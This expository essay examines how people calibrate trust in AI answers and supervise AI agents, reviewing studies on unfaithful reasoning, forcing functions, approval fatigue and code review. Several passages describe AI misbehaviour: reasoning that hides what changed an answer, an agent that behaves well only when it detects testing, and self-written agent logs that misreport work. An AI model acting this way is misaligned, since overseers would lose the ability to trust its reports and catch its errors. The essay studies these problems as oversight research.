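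| | Accepting right answers | Accepting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | +0.54 | +0.71 |
| More familiar with the topic | +0.35 | +0.42 |
| Question seemed harder for the chatbot | −1.55 | −1.87 |
| Warm tone instead of neutral | +0.66 | +0.72 |
| More pages from other AI tools | +0.53 | −0.16 |
| More ordinary web pages | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Each of the top four factors moved acceptance of right and wrong answers in the same direction and by similar amounts. They seem to have changed how readily people accepted answers without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Even people's sense of which questions were too hard for the chatbot mostly led them to reject its answers to those questions, whether right or wrong.

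Tone is the only factor in the table that the researchers assigned at random. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, with emojis and friendly remarks added. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that people accepted more of the warm chatbot's wrong answers. Acceptance of right answers rose almost as much, though that increase narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth probably made people more likely to accept answers in general.

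Consulting another AI was the only factor clearly associated with accepting more right answers but not more wrong ones. Visiting ordinary web pages was not clearly associated with either. This may be because the researchers wrote most of the questions around topics on which web sources conflict, and chose the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. Someone who searched the web could easily find the same mistake, much as a dispatcher would if she checked the agent's weather report against the feed it came from.

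A chatbot that gets half of such questions wrong does not represent current models in everyday use well. The researchers had planned to use questions that earlier models had failed, but newer models could answer most of them. As errors become rarer, people have less reason to open links, so they may do so even less often.

### When displayed reasoning is not the real reasoning

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its answer. Many language models display a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may not be faithful, though it is natural to read it that way, because a model can write a sensible argument for an answer it reached in some other way. Fok and Weld mention Daniel Kahneman's view that people, too, often answer by quick intuition and work out a justification afterwards.

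For a single decision, an unfaithful reason can still be useful. If the agent cites fog on the valley road, the dispatcher can call a driver and check, even if fog had nothing to do with the agent's choice. Fok and Weld therefore argue that whether people can verify an explanation matters more here than whether it is faithful. A display of thousands of numerical weights could be faithful and still be useless to the dispatcher, because nobody could check them by hand.

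Trust based on transparency, however, extends beyond a single decision. After fifty routes with accurate remarks about the weather, the dispatcher will expect the agent to consider the weather on the fifty-first. Suppose the agent actually repeats whichever route worked last time and then writes a reason that fits. Every reason she checked was true, but she has learned nothing about how the agent chooses. When a storm closes the north road, the agent may recommend that road again and give poor visibility in the valley as the reason. Her trust is misplaced because it depends on a method the agent doesn't use. She may be worse off than someone who knows only the agent's record, because she thinks she knows when it will fail.

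Experiments on explanations are badly suited to detecting this problem because many use explanations that are unfaithful by design. For Bansal's law questions, a machine-learning model chose the answers and one of the researchers wrote the arguments. In most of the experiments in Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2026), a random draw decided whether the simulated AI would be right, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written an argument for each possible answer. These arguments played no part in choosing the answers, yet they changed people's decisions.

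Even explanations written by a real model need careful interpretation. In their final experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason had the language model Llama 3.1 write ten chains of reasoning for each question and used the most common answer as its recommendation. People then saw one of the chains that supported that answer, although the recommendation depended on all ten.

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the displayed reasoning mentions it. Suppose they ask a model 200 questions, then repeat each one with a note suggesting a wrong answer. The model switches to the suggested answer on 60 questions, but its reasoning mentions the note on only 24 of them. On the other 36 (60 per cent), the reasoning omits something that very probably changed the answer. A model could do well on this test and still omit other influences, such as a preference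 it acquired in training.

None of the user experiments described here measured faithfulness in this way. They show how people respond to displayed reasoning, but not how often that reasoning accurately predicts what a current model will do next.

### Asking for the person's own answer first

Designers can also change how people use an explanation. For example, they can make a dispatcher choose a route before she sees the agent's, so that its answer and reasons don't shape her initial thinking. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think at the moment of decision.

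Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, and some of these also saw its confidence. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

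The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for right suggestions are rough estimates calculated from the other two columns.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing function | 67% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing functions cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 per cent. They did not significantly change accuracy over all the meals, apparently because people also made less use of right suggestions. On meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI.

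Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing functions, so the results don't show that answering first is better than waiting or clicking a button. All three take effort, and a 30-second wait on each of fifty routes would take the dispatcher 25 minutes. People rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64.

The benefits also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers with both the ingredient and the replacement right rose from 2 to 11 per cent. For everyone else it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Yet the people who benefited most trusted and liked the forcing functions less than the simpler displays.

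Across the experiment, people who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, but not significantly more of its right ones. Hussein and colleagues found the opposite for transparency-based trust in the swarm experiment. The two results don't directly conflict, because Buçinca and colleagues asked only whether people trusted the AI's suggestions, not why. Even so, we can't assume that people who have seen an explanation trust the AI because of it, or trust it wisely.

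With language models, people can also combine their own answer with the model's. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 34 people use a company document to answer staff questions, with help from a language model whose output sometimes included invented text. Forcing functions improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from invented text. People often added the model's text to their own already correct answer, even when the two conflicted. A dispatcher who did this might send drivers instructions both to take the north road and to avoid it.

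### Changing the explanation to suit the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason gave people different explanations depending on how much they trusted the AI. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Everyone answered first, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

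These ratings were related to what people did next. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Across three versions of the task, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Srinivasan and Thomason calculated these correlations from averages at each trust rating, which removes much of the variation between individual decisions, so they are not directly comparable with the average of 0.15 that Patton found.

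When someone's trust was 4 or lower, the system added an argument for its answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong, often in uncertain language such as "it is possible that". In the experiment with Llama, 30 people received these explanations and 30 received none. The results cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

| | Accepted right answers when trust was low | Accepted wrong answers when trust was high | Final answer correct when trust was low or high |
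|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 56% | 58% |
| Explanation chosen by trust | 56% | 42% | 68% |

Matching explanations to trust therefore reduced both kinds of mistake. The earlier experiments with simulated AIs had similar results. Always showing a supporting argument worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. After a supporting argument appeared, people had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance among people whose trust was high. A pause did not help when trust was low, at least when it came before the recommendation with a message that the AI was thinking. (It wasn't doing any extra thinking, so that message was itself unfaithful.)

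The method is hard to use outside an experiment. It requires a measure of how much the user trusts the system, and asking after every decision would be tiresome. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's past interactions, but their best estimates correlated at only about 0.5 with the real ratings and were poor at detecting very high or low trust. People in the experiment also learned after every problem whether the AI had been right, whereas a dispatcher may not find out for hours, if at all.

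The system also shows sceptics only reasons to accept and believers only reasons to doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that someone could use the same technique to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the system is estimating their trust.

Very high trust can be justified. The simulated AIs were right on 64 or 71 per cent of problems, so a trust rating of 9 or 10 was usually too high. The same rating is reasonable for a routing agent that is right 99 per cent of the time, and adding doubts to its every recommendation would mostly give the dispatcher reasons to reject good routes.

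## Supervising AI agents that work alone on long tasks

Suppose the dispatcher stops judging single routes and asks an agent to organise a whole week of deliveries. The agent reads the orders, looks up road reports, books drivers, reserves fuel and sends instructions, taking 200 actions. If each action has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, about 18 per cent of such jobs will contain at least one wrong action. If the chance of each action being right falls to 99 per cent, about 87 per cent of jobs will contain one.

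She can supervise the job in several ways, and acceptance, rejection and checking mean something different in each.

| How she supervises | Acceptance | Rejection | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Clicking "yes" | Clicking "no" | Reading the proposed action |
| Approves a plan | Letting the agent start | Asking for another plan | Comparing the plan with what she wants |
| Watches and interrupts | Letting the agent continue | Stopping it | Following its log |
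| Reviews finished work | Using the result | Sending it back | Testing the result |

Approving 200 actions at ten seconds each takes a supervisor 33 minutes, and some mistakes don't show in any single action. For example, six bookings for Tuesday can each look fine even though the depot is closed on Tuesdays. She could catch that by reviewing the agent's plan before work starts, but the agent may later depart from the plan. If she watches the agent work instead, doing nothing counts as acceptance, so when she misses an error, she makes an error of omission. Reviewing only the finished work takes one decision, but by then the agent has already sent the instructions to the drivers.

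Late review is reasonable when a supervisor can undo the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's AI models, estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a job of 200 actions would include one or two irreversible ones. But the rate may be higher in other work, such as sending out trucks, because about half the actions in the study were in software engineering, where mistakes are easier to undo.

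### How often people approve an agent's actions

Much of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

Anthropic thinks the 97 per cent approval rate suggests that many users approve commands without reading them. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent.

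People may reject plans more often because one plan covers many actions and so is more worth reading. They also know better than the agent what they want, so they can check the plan against that. But someone may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind or wants to add a detail, so the 39 per cent rejection rate isn't a rate of correct rejections.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

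Anthropic used this result to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose and less reason to check. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline was measured across different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

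Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, which makes the decline harder to interpret. If they approved 97 per cent of safe commands early on and 99.5 per cent later, their sensitivity would have stayed at about 0.9 and only their criterion would have moved. That would fit the earlier finding that people become more willing to answer "nothing wrong" when errors are rare. But a sensitivity of 0.9 is low for a clearly dangerous command, so many testers probably weren't reading the requests at all.

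Many users also avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

### Are experienced users complacent?

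Claude Code users let the agent work more freely as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more. People with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

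Anthropic favours the explanation that automatic approval rises because experienced users switch from approving each step to watching for trouble, although the rise looks like complacency. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less convinced and stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Interruptions could rise even if people intervened less overall. Suppose a new user receives four permission requests per turn and rejects 3 per cent of them. She rejects at least one request in about 11 per cent of turns and interrupts in another 5 per cent, so she intervenes in about 16 per cent of turns. An experienced user who approves every request automatically and interrupts in 9 per cent of turns interrupts more often than the new user but intervenes less.

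People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14 per cent came when people already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The sample covers users in general, so it doesn't show whether the extra interruptions by experienced users were corrections.

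Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each action. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have supervised differently from the start. The comparison included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

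People can be right to intervene less as an agent improves. When Anthropic's staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But a language model judged whether each task succeeded, so some of those successes may have contained errors that nobody noticed.

None of these figures counts the errors that people missed, so they can't show which of the two interpretations is right. If experienced users are watching for trouble, they should catch a planted error at least as often as new users who approve each action. That standard may be low, since the paid testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

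The agent can also stop by itself to ask a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions can direct a person's attention to a difficult decision, but someone who waits for them is relying on the agent to recognise when it needs help. An agent that wrongly assumes the depot is open on Tuesday has no reason to ask about it.

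### Do plans and logs help people catch errors?

To interrupt at the right moment, the dispatcher has to follow what the agent is doing, usually by reading a log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When the log listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, people missed small errors that had serious effects.

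The researchers then tried a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, which could let a dispatcher check more jobs in the same time. They also felt more confident in their judgements, which is a drawback because their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

A list of assumptions seems like an ideal way to show an agent's reasons, because an entry such as "Depot open on Tuesday" is short and easy to check. One difficulty the researchers found is that people's standards for a correct result were subjective and changed over time. If the dispatcher hasn't decided whether a delivery can be a day late, she can't say whether the agent was wrong to assume that a late delivery was acceptable.

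*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises other research that supports this. In one study, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant produced. In interviews, 17 developers said they supervised agents by spot checks and rules of thumb. A comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents found that the method had more effect on how many problematic actions people were exposed to than on their ability to correct them. A company might therefore reduce harm by changing how its staff supervise an agent, even if they become no better at fixing its mistakes.

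Understanding a log is also different from judging the work. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a new display by asking eight people what the agent did, how it spent its time and what it produced. A dispatcher could answer all such questions about her agent's bookings and still not notice that it had booked the wrong day.

The summaries people read are often written by the agents themselves and can be incomplete or wrong, just as a model's displayed reasoning can be an inaccurate account of how it reached an answer. Software can instead record every command automatically. That record is harder to get wrong, but it is longer, and few people will read 200 entries closely.

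People can miss defects even when they test the result. In the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 people accepted plausible work without evaluating it thoroughly, and realised this only afterwards. In the main experiment, some participants never produced evidence that could have revealed a hidden defect, while others had such evidence but misread it.

### When agents produce more than people can review

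In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set out to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then, it attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI in its own labelling.

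The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If average size grew in proportion to the median, each reviewer had about three and a half times as much code to read.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

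Judging by their comments, reviewers did no less careful work in total than before. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, 21 per cent of the later ones was about two thirds more than 39 per cent of the earlier ones. But about nine times as many pull requests now had no human review. That looks more like a limit on people's capacity than growing trust in AI, especially since AI-written code was no less likely than other code to receive human review and drew about 9 per cent more comments.

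The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that accepting more code unread did little immediate harm, either because the code was good or because automated reviewers caught the errors. However, developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem and chooses to fix it that way. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out defects that appear later or code that is harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had generous budgets for AI tools.

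Reviewers' own accounts support both readings of experienced users' behaviour. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of the 322 people asked about changes in their role, 71 per cent agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. But in another part of the survey, 47 per cent said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19 per cent said it had become less common.

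A reviewer who worries that she is checking too little doesn't trust the code much, but she may approve it anyway. Even if that makes her complacent, lowering her trust wouldn't help, because she lacks time. Reviewing with AI may not save her enough time either. Most developers in the survey thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who reviewed with AI found it no easier to keep up with the volume.

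### What a good record justifies

Reviewers who can't read everything often decide what to accept unread by looking at who produced it. One developer told Newman and colleagues that a coworker whose code typically worked used to get a lighter review. The developer now scrutinises every change as if an intern had written it, because the coworker may have submitted AI-written code without engaging with it. The coworker earned that good record through a process they may no longer use.

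Philosophers known as process reliabilists also tie justification to the process, holding that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, someone who counts five trucks is justified in believing there are five, even if she can't explain how her eyes and brain work.

Computational reliabilism applies this idea to computers. *Grounds for trust* (2019) set it out for simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to other algorithms, including machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output, even if she doesn't understand how the algorithm works, as long as it is reliable, meaning it produces true outputs most of the time.

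A high test score isn't enough to show that an algorithm is reliable, however. Durán looks for indicators of reliability in an algorithm's technical performance, in the scientific and expert knowledge that went into it, and in whether other people have tested, debated and replicated its results. One of his examples is a neural network that sorted ID photos into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 per cent accuracy. He argues that its makers were still not justified in believing that a person it labelled a criminal was one, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network didn't take into account.

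The dispatcher could therefore be justified in believing that her agent's schedule is sound if the agent had done well in independent tests on similar jobs, if people who know road haulage had helped design it, and if other firms had confirmed the results. This evidence goes beyond a count of good weeks, and she could have it without reading the log.

Even if a supervisor is justified in believing that an agent's schedule is sound, she may still need to check it before sending the trucks. An agent that is right most of the time can still be wrong 40 per cent of the time. Smart, James and colleagues argue that where deploying a model requires moral justification, reliability can't provide it, and people need to build robust human processes around the model's outputs.

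The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a related objection, that some errors are serious enough that they should end our confidence in an algorithm even if they are rare. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* responds with conditions meant to prevent such errors. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of a diagnostic system that generally agrees with cancer specialists but tells one patient with cancer that she is healthy. The system still counts as reliable, and they leave open whether doctors may keep relying on it. The checking rule helps here because it considers how often errors occur separately from how much loss each one causes, so a doctor can reasonably believe that a result is probably right and still order a second test.

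### Which past jobs count?

An agent's track record shows how reliable it was on particular tasks in particular conditions. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that AI systems are often reliable on the inputs people usually give them and unreliable on others. One image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions but got 97 per cent of possible poses wrong, and labelled an overturned fire truck as a bobsled. A reliable system can also become unreliable when conditions change. When the covid-19 pandemic altered what people bought, programs that had forecast demand accurately became highly inaccurate.

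Buijsman suggests measuring reliability over inputs similar to the one at hand. This is sensible, but the dispatcher has to know which similarities matter. A snowy week may look ordinary to her even though the agent's fuel estimates depend heavily on temperature. She could learn what matters from some account of how the agent works, so a little transparency makes a reliability record easier to use.

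A new model version further weakens the evidence from an agent's track record. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of jobs contain a serious error, a supervisor would need to see about 300 jobs in a row without one. At one job a week, that takes nearly six years, and the developer will probably have replaced the model many times by then. The old record is still some evidence if the new version is similar, but she can't tell how similar it is from the old results.

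An agent might also behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose every test job uses invented towns and no real driver ever replies. An agent that notices these signs could follow its instructions strictly in tests and cut corners in real work. Running more tests of the same kind would not make its record better evidence of how it behaves outside them.

Durán replies to all three objections. He defines reliability as a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases, not merely as a track record. Past results are evidence of that propensity, but they can be poor evidence. He also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and that claims of reliability stay open to correction. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for instance, did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

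This reply defends the theory but is less help to the dispatcher, who can observe an agent's results but not its propensities. Its practical value is in the other indicators. Careful design and independent testing by the same developer give her some reason to trust a new version before it has any record. They help less if the agent recognises tests. She would then need results from real jobs that someone checked without the agent being able to tell.

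In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) doubts that an account of reliability can leave out a system's internal features, and also names opacity about errors as a problem. This opacity makes it harder for a supervisor to find related errors. If a dispatcher can see that an agent booked a closed depot because it used last year's calendar, she knows which other bookings to check.

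### Displayed reasoning needs a record too

Durán and Pozzi argue that transparency also needs justification. Researchers commonly explain an algorithm with a second system, which may be biased or leave out something important. Explaining the second system would take a third, and so on. This "transparency regress" ends only when people can examine an explanation for themselves, or when they accept one as reliable without examining it. In the second case, transparency depends on evidence of reliability, which it was supposed to replace.

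The argument is strong against explanations of how an agent reached its result, but weaker against claims about the world, which the dispatcher can check herself. On a long task, however, she can't make phone calls to check 200 actions, so she has to take most of the log on trust.

How much a clean log should reassure a supervisor depends on how often the agent's logs reveal serious errors. Suppose 10 per cent of jobs contain a serious error, and the supervisor always spots an error that the log reveals. If logs reveal 90 per cent of serious errors, a clean log lowers the chance of one from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If they reveal only half, the chance is still about 5 per cent. Someone has to compare a sample of logs with what the agent actually did to find out what share of errors the logs reveal.

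Both kinds of record depend on people continuing to check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated users who got accurate information about an AI only when they verified its answers. When they could see their peers accepting answers unchecked, the measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making other people's checks visible reversed the effect. Biswas built peer influence into the model, so the result is only a prediction about real workplaces, worth testing at companies where reviewers can see how many changes their colleagues approve without comment.

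Pooling checks would also let the dispatcher reach 300 jobs. If 100 depots used the same version of the agent for similar work, they could collect 300 jobs in three weeks. But a job counts towards the record only if someone has checked it thoroughly enough that they would have found a serious error.
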